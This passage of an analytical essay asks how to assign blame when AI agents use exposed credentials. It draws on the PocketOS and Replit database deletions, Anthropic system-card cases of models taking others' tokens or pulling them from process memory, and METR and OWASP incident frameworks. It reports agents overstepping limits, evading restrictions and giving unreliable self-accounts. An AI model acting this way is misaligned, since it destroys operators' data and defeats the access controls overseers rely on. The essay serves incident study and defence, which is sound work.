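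The same calculation applies to the people who left the token there. If the former employee saw a 1-in-100 chance that somebody would misuse it with this result, the employee's blame is 1/100. If the booking company later learned that its agent often searches folders for tokens, and put the chance at 1 in 2, its blame for leaving the token in place would be 1/2. Evidence that agents search for credentials can therefore increase the blame for exposing them. It also increases the blame of a developer that knows about this behavior and releases the model anyway.

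These definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the other options a party had. Chockler and Halpern say both seem necessary for a moral judgement, so a high score does not mean the party did wrong.

### How people choose among causes

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal. Some of the psychological evidence for this refinement comes from *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009), which begins with an earlier experiment about a university department. Administrative assistants there are allowed to take pens from the receptionist's desk and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs one and finds none left. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), participants gave an average rating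 of 5.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and 2.8 to the claim that the assistant did.

To test whether people had simply blamed the professor and called that causation, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people stories in which something broke a norm but nobody was to blame for the result. In one, a doctor and a pharmacist both approve a drug, the doctor against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. In the other, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch a battery, though only one of them is supposed to.

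| Story | Factor that broke a norm | Factor that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Doctor's approval: 3.9 | Pharmacist's approval: 2.5 |
| Machine | Red wire: 4.9 | Black wire: 2.7 |

The 327 philosophers in the sample showed the same pattern. The machine case provides stronger evidence than the drug case, where the doctor's rating was still slightly below the middle of the scale. Summers also notes emerging evidence that judgements of blame can influence causal judgements when someone breaks a moral norm, so the question of bias remains open.

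Hitchcock and Knobe think the habit of singling out what was abnormal as the cause is useful. When something goes wrong, many changes would have prevented it, and people need to know which is worth making. Restoring what is normal tends to work in other cases too, and is less likely to cause new problems than adding a second abnormality to cancel the first.

Leaving a token exposed breaks a norm, and so does using one without permission. The experiments therefore do not settle which of the two an investigator should choose as the cause, but they help explain why investigators disagree. In Hitchcock and Knobe's account, people combine what usually happens with what ought to happen into a single sense of what is normal. A security engineer who assumes that someone is always looking for tokens will see the agent's search as part of the background and the exposure as abnormal. A developer that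 expects its model to stop when a server refuses a request may see the search as abnormal. Hart and Honoré similarly argued that oxygen is normally a background condition of a fire but becomes the cause in a laboratory that was supposed to exclude it.

### The case for keeping the convention

The convention's practical argument, that the owner of an exposed token can fix the exposure, still applies when agents do the searching. Removing the token protects against thieves, careless employees and every kind of agent. Retraining a model changes only how likely that model is to use what it finds. The older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal, associated with the judge and scholar Richard Posner, to place responsibility on whoever can avoid a loss most cheaply. For a single known token, that is usually its owner.

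An owner has to know about a token before removing it, and finding every forgotten token in a large company takes a lot of work. When an agent uses a stranger's token, the agent's operator cannot close the exposure and the token's owner cannot control the agent. The argument from control therefore supports asking each of them to correct what they control, and it gives no reason to name only the exposure as the root cause.

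Another argument for the convention is that blaming the model can excuse the companies involved. A model cannot pay compensation or lose customers. If an incident report gives "the model's decision" as the root cause, readers may think less about who trained the model, who gave it access and who left the token in the folder. Hitchcock and Knobe's results make this worry plausible, because participants tended to treat possible causes as competing. Participants disagreed that the assistant had caused the shortage of pens, apparently because the professor was a better candidate.

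Chockler and Halpern note that under a standard principle of American law, one wrongdoer's responsibility is not reduced because another also caused the injury. A report can likewise name the agent's conduct and say which company should answer for it. Naming only the exposure has the opposite risk of excusing the developer, which might never have to explain why its model searched for a token. The objection still counts heavily against any report that names only the model.

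### The case for changing it

Removing one exposed token does not change how the agent will treat the next one it finds. If the booking company removes one of twelve tokens, eleven remain, and the agent's use scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility both before and after. Hitchcock and Knobe's preference for corrections that also work in similar situations would then favour changing the agent. A developer that succeeds in teaching a model to stop and report when it is refused access also protects every other company that runs the model, including those that have not found their own exposed tokens.

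Defenders of the convention can reply that a competent investigation would deal with all twelve tokens and the habit behind them. They can also make the same objection to correcting one model, which leaves other models and human thieves able to use the same token. A company can search its files for tokens far more reliably than a developer can establish that a model will never use one, because a model that stops in a test might still search when the task or the error message is different.

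These are good reasons to keep fixing exposures, but the findings should still include the agent's conduct, because the booking company's clean-up would cover only its own files and the same model might be working in another company's files the next day. How much each correction achieves depends largely on how many tokens are exposed and how many people or agents are likely to use them. In a private folder with dozens of tokens and one reader that searches for them, changing the agent may prevent more harm than removing the token it used. On a public page that anyone can read, the owner has to remove the token first, whatever the owner or the developer concludes about the agent.

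## Two deleted databases and the competing accounts of responsibility (July 2025 to May 2026)

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted a live database that the company had let it access. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service for building and hosting applications. Beatrice Nolan reported for Fortune that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on all changes to the system.

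Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the deletion was Replit's problem and called it "Unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible". Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. That October, it introduced a seven-day period for recovering deleted databases (Replit, 2025).

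These changes limit what the agent can reach or make its mistakes reversible, so they would help even if the agent ignored another freeze. Masad could also hardly blame anyone else, because Replit supplied the agent, hosted the database and connected the two. The agent did not need to find an exposed credential. In an incident nine months later, an agent did find one, and four companies were involved.

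### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a long post on the social network X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, set to run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It rented servers and storage from Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS was therefore the operator, Anthropic the developer and Railway the service provider. Cursor's maker was a fourth party, whose software gives the model its tools and some of its instructions.

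The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system, when it found a credential mismatch. It decided, without being asked, to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it in a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database, along with the backups. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

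The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

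The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, though sources disagree about the date. Crane's own post, written on a Saturday, places the deletion on the previous afternoon and describes 23 April as the day before it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also give 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Leib's report for ABC News, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would also put it on Saturday.

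Crane wrote the post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane had made contact. The harm was therefore about two days without the latest three months of records, plus the work of reconstructing them. The figure in descriptions of a "30-hour outage" comes from the time between the deletion and Crane's post.

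### Crane's account and Railway's

Crane called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". Crane's case against Cursor was that PocketOS had followed the industry's advice by paying for what Crane considered the best model on sale and writing explicit safety rules for the project. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands and a Plan Mode in which the agent could only read until somebody approved its plan. Crane also cited earlier failures, and said that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode after an agent kept running commands that the user had told it not to run.

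Crane thought Railway's failings were "arguably worse", because they were part of the service's design and affected every customer. The API had deleted a live volume without asking for confirmation, the backups were deleted with it, and a token made for domains had unlimited power. Railway had meanwhile been promoting a new connection for AI agents. Crane said less about Anthropic, leaving the model's responsibility for a later article, and listed no failures by PocketOS. When critics on social media said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

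Crane's reply shows how this case differs from Replit, since PocketOS never gave the agent the domain token or told it to look for one. But the token was in a file the agent could read, and PocketOS had decided where to store the token and which files to open to the agent. The reply therefore shows that the agent's search was a cause, but the exposure was still a cause too.

Cooper's first reaction, which Crane quoted, was that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". In the later statement to Leib, Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions and had "decided to call a legacy endpoint", an old route into the API that lacked Railway's usual delay before deletion. "Rogue customer AI" assigns the AI to the customer, and "granted" suggests that PocketOS authorised the access. But in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post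 on Railway's own blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the agent "found" the token on the user's machine, which agrees with Crane.

Abdelwahab conceded more than Cooper did. Railway's web dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API deleted it immediately. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab admitted that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the narrower choices obvious. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API within days and delayed the deletion of backups too. It also promised to look again at how it presents token permissions. Railway's *Changelog #0288* gave the reason for the first change: "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". (Curl is a program for sending web requests from the command line.)

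Abdelwahab wrote that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing something unrelated, then in the next sentence described it as a next-word predictor doing what such machines do. The first description implies a choice by the agent that can be investigated, which conflicts with the second, where attention shifts to whoever gave the agent the freedom to act. Railway had a commercial reason to avoid harsh criticism of agents in general, since the same post promotes its own agent and its connection for other companies' agents.

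Cursor and Anthropic did not explain the deletion in the first days. Leib asked both for comment, and Live Science was waiting for a reply from Anthropic. After the recovery, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that neither had addressed its part in the deletion. The operator and the service provider were therefore left to argue over responsibility without the two companies best placed to explain or change the agent's behaviour.

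### How much a Railway token could do

Crane claimed that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had full administrator powers. A pre-incident version of Railway's *Public API Reference* contradicts much of this and lists three kinds of token. A personal token reaches everything in the user's account, and users are told not to share it. A team token reaches one team's resources. A project token works in only one environment, such as staging, within one project.

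Crane was right, however, that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. For *Empty Pockets*, a critical Daily WTF article about the incident, a developer who had never used Railway tried creating a project token and found no way to choose which actions it would allow. Even the narrowest kind of token could do anything within its environment, so one made to change web addresses in the live system could also delete that system's volumes. The developer also saw no prominent warning about this while creating the token, which supports Crane's complaint about the process.

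Abdelwahab's statement that "the right scope existed" is therefore too generous to Railway. PocketOS used the domain token for its services' custom domains, which were probably on the live system. A project token for that environment could not have affected the rest of the account, but Railway would still have accepted the command to delete the database. A token confined to staging would have stopped the agent only if the volume belonged to the live system alone. Some commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, concluded that staging and the live system shared the volume, though neither Crane nor Abdelwahab said so. PocketOS could have reduced the excess privilege with Railway's three kinds of token, but none could be limited to managing domains.

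Railway's *Public API*, a fuller version of the documentation, likewise sorts tokens by the resources they reach, not by the operations they allow. A separate system, OAuth, lets users grant selected permissions to outside applications. In a guide to authentication, Railway advises customers to pick "the narrowest token that does the job". That advice is sound, but it leaves the gap that Crane identified.

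Crane's claim that Railway stored backups inside the volume also needs correcting. Crane inferred this from Railway's *Backups*, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explained that the old API route had deleted the backups along with the volume in a way that made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site. PocketOS could not use those copies without Railway's help, so they were of no practical use to it for most of the weekend. A Railway customer, tlonny, had raised the risk before the incident, asking on Railway's forum in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* how to keep backups safe if someone accidentally wiped a live volume.

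### Developers who blamed the customer

Many developers on Hacker News held Crane responsible, and some blamed nobody else. They argued that PocketOS had run an unpredictable program where it could read live credentials, had not checked how Railway's tokens and backups worked, and had kept no recent copy of its data elsewhere. One compared the incident to an engineer deleting a table from the live database by mistake. Several objected most to the tone of Crane's post, which criticised two suppliers and admitted no fault. The developers who blamed Crane were bluntly applying the older convention, because they treated the agent as a hazard that a competent owner should have contained.

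Other developers divided the blame. One said storing the token was bad practice but an understandable mistake, because the token allowed more than PocketOS had believed. Another said Railway should have warned customers clearly about what a token could do. A third sympathised with Crane for relying on Cursor's advertised safeguards, and a fourth added that customers have to trust their suppliers at some point. Crane joined the discussion and wrote that PocketOS had followed Cursor's rules and thought it had protected its keys.

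The Daily WTF faulted PocketOS for leaving the token exposed and for having stopped taking backups outside Railway. It also argued that a disaster is never the fault of just one person or supplier, and criticised Railway's tokens. The article is less convincing about Cursor. It notes that Cursor requires a person to approve actions taken through third-party connections, unless the customer has turned approval off. But the agent sent its command directly with curl, which is a shell command, and the Cursor documentation that Crane quoted describes guardrails that "can stop shell executions".

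There is also a dispute over whether anyone was supervising the agent. A Hacker News commenter quoted a later post from Crane's X account, according to which the agent "wasn't autonomous" and had been in Plan Mode. If so, Cursor's software ran a destructive command it should have held for approval, and the complaint that Crane let an agent run unsupervised is much weaker. One commenter thought the claim must be exaggerated, while others had seen agents edit files in similar modes. The session log might resolve the dispute, but Crane's post reproduced only the final command and the agent's later explanation.

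*Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026), published in Security Magazine, quotes security company executives who were similarly split. John Gallagher of Viakoo said that PocketOS had "handed the keys" to the agent. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace denied that access control had broken down and blamed guardrails that the model could disregard. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which sells access management, was struck that the agent "decided to do it", but called the incident an access control failure. The executives' diagnoses tended to match their companies' products, so their comments are better evidence of how the industry framed the event than of its cause.

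The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The summary does not mention the token, Railway or the recovery. The entry is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Its purpose is to decide whether an AI system was involved in a real harm, so it gives no reason for ranking the agent's decision above the other causes.

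### What each correction would have changed

Several of these causes pass the but-for test. In the table below, the harm is the two days PocketOS spent without three months of its records.

| Proposed cause | Would removing it have prevented the harm? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Token stored in a readable file | Yes, unless the agent had found another token or another route | Crane's post announced no new rule for PocketOS |
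| Token's account-wide scope | Only if the replacement excluded the live environment or volume deletion | Railway promised to make the choice of scope clearer |
| No confirmation step in the API | Uncertain, because the agent might have confirmed the command itself | Railway introduced a delay instead |
| Immediate deletion through the API | Yes, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes | Railway added a 48-hour delay |
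| Loss of access to the backups | Mostly, because PocketOS could have restored recent data itself | Railway delayed the deletion of backups |
| No recent backup outside Railway | Mostly, for the same reason | PocketOS restored its old copy; Crane's post announced no new backup system |
| Cursor's failure to block the command | Yes, if a person had then read and refused it | Cursor had announced nothing when Tom's Hardware reported |
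| Agent's decision to delete a volume, and its search for a token | Yes | Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had announced a change when Tom's Hardware reported |

Crane stressed the missing confirmation step, but several programmers on Hacker News doubted that it would have helped. An agent that has already gone looking for a token can probably also answer "yes" or send a second command. Crane's proposal was stricter and required an approval, for instance by email or text message, that an agent could not complete. Commenters described intermediate measures at other cloud companies, such as an Amazon setting that somebody must switch off before deleting a protected resource and a Google setting that keeps a database's backups for some days after its deletion. An agent with an all-powerful token could presumably switch off the Amazon setting.

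A delay is more dependable because it does not require the agent to pause or anyone to judge the command in advance. Somebody only has to notice the loss in time, and Crane noticed almost immediately. Railway mentioned "a runaway script or an overeager agent" when it explained the change, and the delay works equally well against either.

The delay protects only volumes on Railway, though. An agent that looks for a token when a credential fails could find one for a payment service or an email account in the same files, and nobody can recall a payment or a message after 48 hours the way Railway can restore a volume. The corrections that would cover those cases are for PocketOS to clear tokens out of its files, Cursor to limit what the agent can read and run, and Anthropic to change how the model responds to a failed credential. Railway made the most visible repairs because it controlled the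 point of deletion and faced a public complaint, so those repairs are not evidence that its API was the main cause.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent first quoted an instruction never to guess, in capitals and with an expletive. It then wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether different environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. Finally, it listed the principles it said it had violated. Crane called this a confession and "the agent on the record, in writing". Guccione found the answer "revealing" and concluded that the agent had bypassed explicit rules.

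The answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model writes by continuing the text it is given, which by then included the safety rules, the command, the discovery of the loss and Crane's question. The Daily WTF argues that the model could name the rules it had broken simply because they were in that text. It could have done so whether or not the rules had affected its earlier behaviour. A different model given the same session and question might have written much the same apology without having deleted anything. Live Science adds that AI agents can write what is likely to please the user, and an apology is an obvious response to an angry customer.

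The contents give further reason for caution. The agent quoted one rule more fully than the others, and that rule forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands". Deleting a storage volume through an API doesn't involve git, which is a tool for tracking versions of code. The agent extended the rule by reasoning that deleting a volume is even worse, which is sensible but may not have occurred to it before the deletion. The text as Crane reproduced it also never mentions the token. It doesn't explain why the agent searched for one, whether the agent noticed that PocketOS had made the token for domains, or whether it thought it was allowed to use it. Those are the most important questions about the agent's conduct for assigning a root cause.

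Replit's agent shows how unreliable such statements can be. It also wrote a remorseful account, calling the deletion a catastrophic failure and attributing it partly to panic. It told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the database would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. Fortune reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. Because the agent was wrong about recovery, its account of its own motives deserves little trust, especially since Lemkin had no way to test it.

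Some developers on Hacker News defended asking an agent to explain its actions. One said that models that write out their reasoning before acting may still have access to it when a user questions them later. Another cited Anthropic's research on introspection as a challenge to the view that models have no access to their earlier thoughts. A third claimed, without giving figures, that models' explanations match independent analyses more often than chance. Others noted that people also invent reasons for their actions, as patients in Roger Sperry's experiments did after surgeons had cut the connection between the halves of their brains. These arguments make it reasonable to treat an agent's explanation as a lead, but investigators would still need to check it against other evidence, as they normally do with a human confession.

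The agent's actions before the deletion are better evidence. According to Crane's account, it searched beyond its task, took a token from an unrelated file and sent a command that named a volume. These steps suggest that it used the token deliberately. It is harder to establish whether it knew what it was deleting. Its task fits the claim that it thought the volume belonged to staging, but the direct evidence for that belief is the answer it wrote afterwards. Any reasoning it recorded before sending the command would be stronger evidence. One Hacker News commenter suggested running a model in a simulated environment until it does something similar, correcting whatever it gives as the reason, and seeing whether the behaviour becomes less common.

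## Incident catalogues and system cards that count the agent's conduct as a cause (August 2025 to May 2026)

The public accounts of PocketOS left out most of what an investigator would need to judge the agent's conduct, which is normal for AI incidents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include an agent's logs or reasoning. Their paper, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposes a framework for identifying the causes of an agent incident and lists the records investigators would need to test each possible cause.

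### Three kinds of factor

The framework borrows from the study of human error in aviation and other dangerous industries. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the preconditions for an unsafe act, and the act itself. A pilot's mistake counts as a cause, and so do the conditions and decisions that made it likely.

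Ezell and colleagues keep the idea of a chain but adapt its levels to agents. System factors come from how companies built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as an unclear task, a tool that fails or more access than the task needs. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come last in the chain and result from the other two kinds of factor. "Cognitive" here refers to observable behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that agents think as people do.

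At PocketOS, the system factors would include Cursor's failure to block the command and whatever in Claude Opus 4.6's training led it to continue after a credential failed. The contextual factors would include the credential mismatch, the domain token in a readable file and Railway's immediate deletion. The agent would have made an error of decision-making when it used that token without asking. If the agent's later account is right, it also guessed without checking that the volume belonged to staging, which would be an error of understanding.

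Like the but-for test, the framework does not rank factors. Ezell and colleagues want the categories to show each company what it could correct. The three categories also have no separate level for the operator's management, where an HFACS analyst would probably put a habit of storing tokens in scripts.

Another difficulty is that "cognitive error" covers both honest mistakes and knowing violations, which need different repairs. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by hiding instructions in an email. They could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a trusted request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

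Better records might separate them. Ezell and colleagues ask developers, and the companies that deploy agents, to keep full activity logs, including the model's written reasoning. They ask for documentation of the exact model version and recent changes to it, and secure access for investigators who need to re-run an incident. They also want tool records to show what each tool allowed, what errors it returned and how the agent gained access to it. Their examples of how an agent gains access include credentials from the user or developer and an account the agent created for itself, but not a credential the agent found. A complete log would probably still show the search.

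Outsiders can rarely get such records. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and it had agreements with some approved customers to keep nothing. Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents, and that an agent's written reasoning does not always match what led to its action. A developer that catches its own model misbehaving on its own computers already has the logs and the model, so it avoids most of the access problems.

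### Two tokens at Anthropic

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model and what faults it found. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in early 2026, describes two episodes from its own staff's trials of the model. In the first, someone asked the model to open a GitHub pull request, which is a proposal to change shared code. The model could not do so because it was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched for a credential and found a GitHub token that somebody had misplaced on an internal system. It used the token, although it was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

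In the second episode, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. Staff had intentionally given the model broad permissions on the computer where it was running, and it found a Slack token there. It used the token to send a question from its user's account to a Slack bot in a public channel.

The case against the model is stronger in the first episode, because the GitHub token belonged to somebody else and the model reportedly knew this. The Slack token belonged to the person the model was working for, and one could argue that the broad permissions covered it. What the model knew about the GitHub token matters most for judging its conduct, but the card's short account does not explain how Anthropic established this.

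Anthropic lists both episodes as cases of acting "irresponsibly in acquiring authentication tokens" and says the model is, more generally, "overly agentic or eager" at times. It does not explain where this tendency came from. The fixes in the card are to the model and its software. Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding product, after finding that better instructions reduced some of the excess initiative in coding. Instructions did not help when the model operated a graphical interface.

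The card says almost nothing about the exposure beyond calling the GitHub token "misplaced". It does not report who left the token there, what it gave access to or whether anyone revoked it. Anthropic was both the developer and the operator, and it owned at least some of the systems involved, so it could have reported fixes to both the model and the handling of credentials. But people read a system card to learn about a model, and the format favours causes in the model.

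Anthropic had also tested for this kind of behaviour. One set of tasks made the honest solution impossible but left an improper one open, such as taking credentials to get past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to take the most blatant improper options. In a separate set of more than 100 coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more cautious than Opus 4.5 about risky commands, including ones that delete data volumes. Yet PocketOS's agent was running Opus 4.6 when it deleted the live volume. A model can improve on its predecessor and still do this occasionally, so the test results are weak evidence about any particular incident.

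The account of these episodes comes from Anthropic. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. The review was not an investigation of the two tokens.

### Searches by Claude Mythos Preview

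Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected users, describes more determined searches. In several cases, earlier versions of the model obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, including ones for messaging services, stored source code and Anthropic's own API. They took these from the memory of running programs, which is closer to an attack than to finding exposed credentials.

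The card describes one such search in detail. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credential. It reported the problem, as the agent in the clinic case should have done. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the files for tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and finally tried to take tokens from the memory of the program supervising it. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the user's reply was a contextual factor, because the model began searching only after the user rejected its honest answer.

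Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during this session with tools that match patterns in the network to concepts. Patterns associated with security risks and unsafe code were active during the search. Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, but concluded that it had some awareness they might be unsafe or cross a boundary. It speculated that the model's drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. One of the tools, which turns internal activity into sentences, can invent details, so its output is not a reliable transcript of the model's thoughts.

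Anthropic then tested whether the pattern for unsafe code affected what the model did. Its researchers re-ran the model from a chosen point in a recorded session, a method called resampling, and strengthened or weakened the pattern each time. Strengthening it sharply reduced the search for credentials, often because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Weakening it also reduced the search, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means and never considered looking in memory. The experiment covers one session with an early version of the model, but it shows that the missing credential did not automatically lead to the search, because the same model in the same situation could stop.

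Anthropic also looked for causes in its own training. It cut off other recorded sessions just before a misaligned action and had two versions of the model continue them, one from before and one from after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The post-trained version took overeager actions more often and destructive ones somewhat less often. The comparison is rough because the earlier version may have been continuing misbehaviour that had already begun in the session. But Anthropic traced some of the unwanted behaviour to training data that had reinforced closely related actions. An incident report that stopped at "the model decided to search" would miss this cause, which only the developer could correct.

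Monitoring of internal use detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. These attempts were most common when the model lacked access it needed or when something had broken, and it sometimes searched for a missing Slack or GitHub credential. An operator can therefore remove one reason for these attempts by giving the agent the access its task needs. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds, nearly all involving earlier versions. The worst of them came to light during monitored use, after a 24-hour round of safety tests had missed the behaviour.

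Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was using unwanted means to complete its user's task and had no hidden goal of its own, and Anthropic's risk report on the model gives the same explanation. Anthropic adjusted the training and believed the final version was greatly improved, but advised users not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still reports occasional reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of users' goals, along with internal evidence that the model was aware of transgressing.

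### METR's two scales

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. Part of the evidence is METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention.

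| Source of the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview | 13 |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each incident for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by acquiring or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers steps to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user.

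Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers run from staying within the bounds of the task, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active human investigation or shutdown. A grader based on Claude Opus 4.7 then places the incident within its tier. For overreach, the placement depends on how hard it would have been for a human to achieve the same thing, and for deception, it depends on how hard the conduct would have been to discover reliably.

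Anthropic's credential episodes fit the overreach scale well. When the model used another user's GitHub token, it clearly took a resource it was not meant to have. The Slack token is less clear, because a grader would first have to decide whether the model's broad permissions covered it. Neither account mentions concealment, so both episodes would presumably score low for deception. METR's definition of overreach includes the word "knowingly", so an agent that sincerely believed it was allowed to use a token would not have overreached. METR acknowledges that public accounts often contain too little information to grade confidently.

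Neither scale records who left a credential exposed, how many people could read it or what it unlocked. The exposure may still affect the score. If overreach within a tier depends on how hard the credential was to get, an agent that takes a token from an open folder should score lower than one that extracts the same token from memory, so the owner's carelessness would make the agent's conduct look less serious.

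The scales also don't measure damage. An agent that reads one private message could score the same as one that deletes a live database if both got past the same safeguards. This suits METR's purpose, which was to assess whether agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how much the agent's conduct contributed to a particular loss.

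METR found that none of the agents had effectively disabled monitors or erased logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But detection does not always prevent harm. An alert after PocketOS's nine-second deletion would have come too late to stop the command.

Of the 24 incidents from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, so the catalogue can't show whether Anthropic's models overreach more often than others or whether Anthropic publishes more about them. METR included only individual incidents that the sources described in enough detail. It took one incident from the Opus 4.6 card, so at most one of the GitHub and Slack episodes has its own entry. None of the public entries came from an operator such as PocketOS. METR also selected its own 18 incidents as the most interesting of a larger number, and it judged more than 100 solutions in its evaluations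 to be cheating.

A catalogue of selected incidents cannot provide a rate either. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* instead applied the same tests to each of 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions. In the public part of that sample, 1.9% of sessions included a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission. The paper measured only one other behaviour, overstating success, so it gives no rate for the use of found credentials.

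### The same events filed under privilege

In December 2025, OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. OWASP presents the list as a starting point for people who build and defend systems that use agents. The list describes types of risk and does not investigate what caused particular incidents.

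A found token fits best under the third entry, Identity and Privilege Abuse. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary by PointGuard AI, which sells controls for agents, gives the example of an inherited token that extends an agent's access beyond its approved scope. The recommended defences include short-lived credentials limited to one task, authorization for each action, and signed records of intent that prevent a token from being used out of context.

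These defences would have helped with the GitHub token. A token made for one short task might have expired before the model found it. A signed record of intent would have done more, because GitHub's server could have checked whether the request matched the token's intended purpose. None of these measures requires knowing why the model went looking for a token.

The tenth entry on OWASP's list, Rogue Agents, covers compromised or misaligned agents that diverge from their intended behaviour, according to Astrix's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped*. The GitHub episode could go there too. Astrix emphasises that three of the top four entries concern identities, tools and delegated trust, which is the kind of problem its security business deals with. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, instead classifies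 the Mythos Preview findings as possible signs that people are losing control of AI systems.

The OWASP category an analyst chooses affects who hears about the problem. If the analyst files the GitHub episode only under Identity and Privilege Abuse, the team that issues tokens may replace the token without learning that the model knew whose it was. If the analyst files it only under Rogue Agents, the developer may retrain the model while the token stays where another person or agent can find it. The categories can overlap, so the analyst can file the episode under both and send it to both teams.

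## Publicly exposed tokens in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident (May to August 2026)

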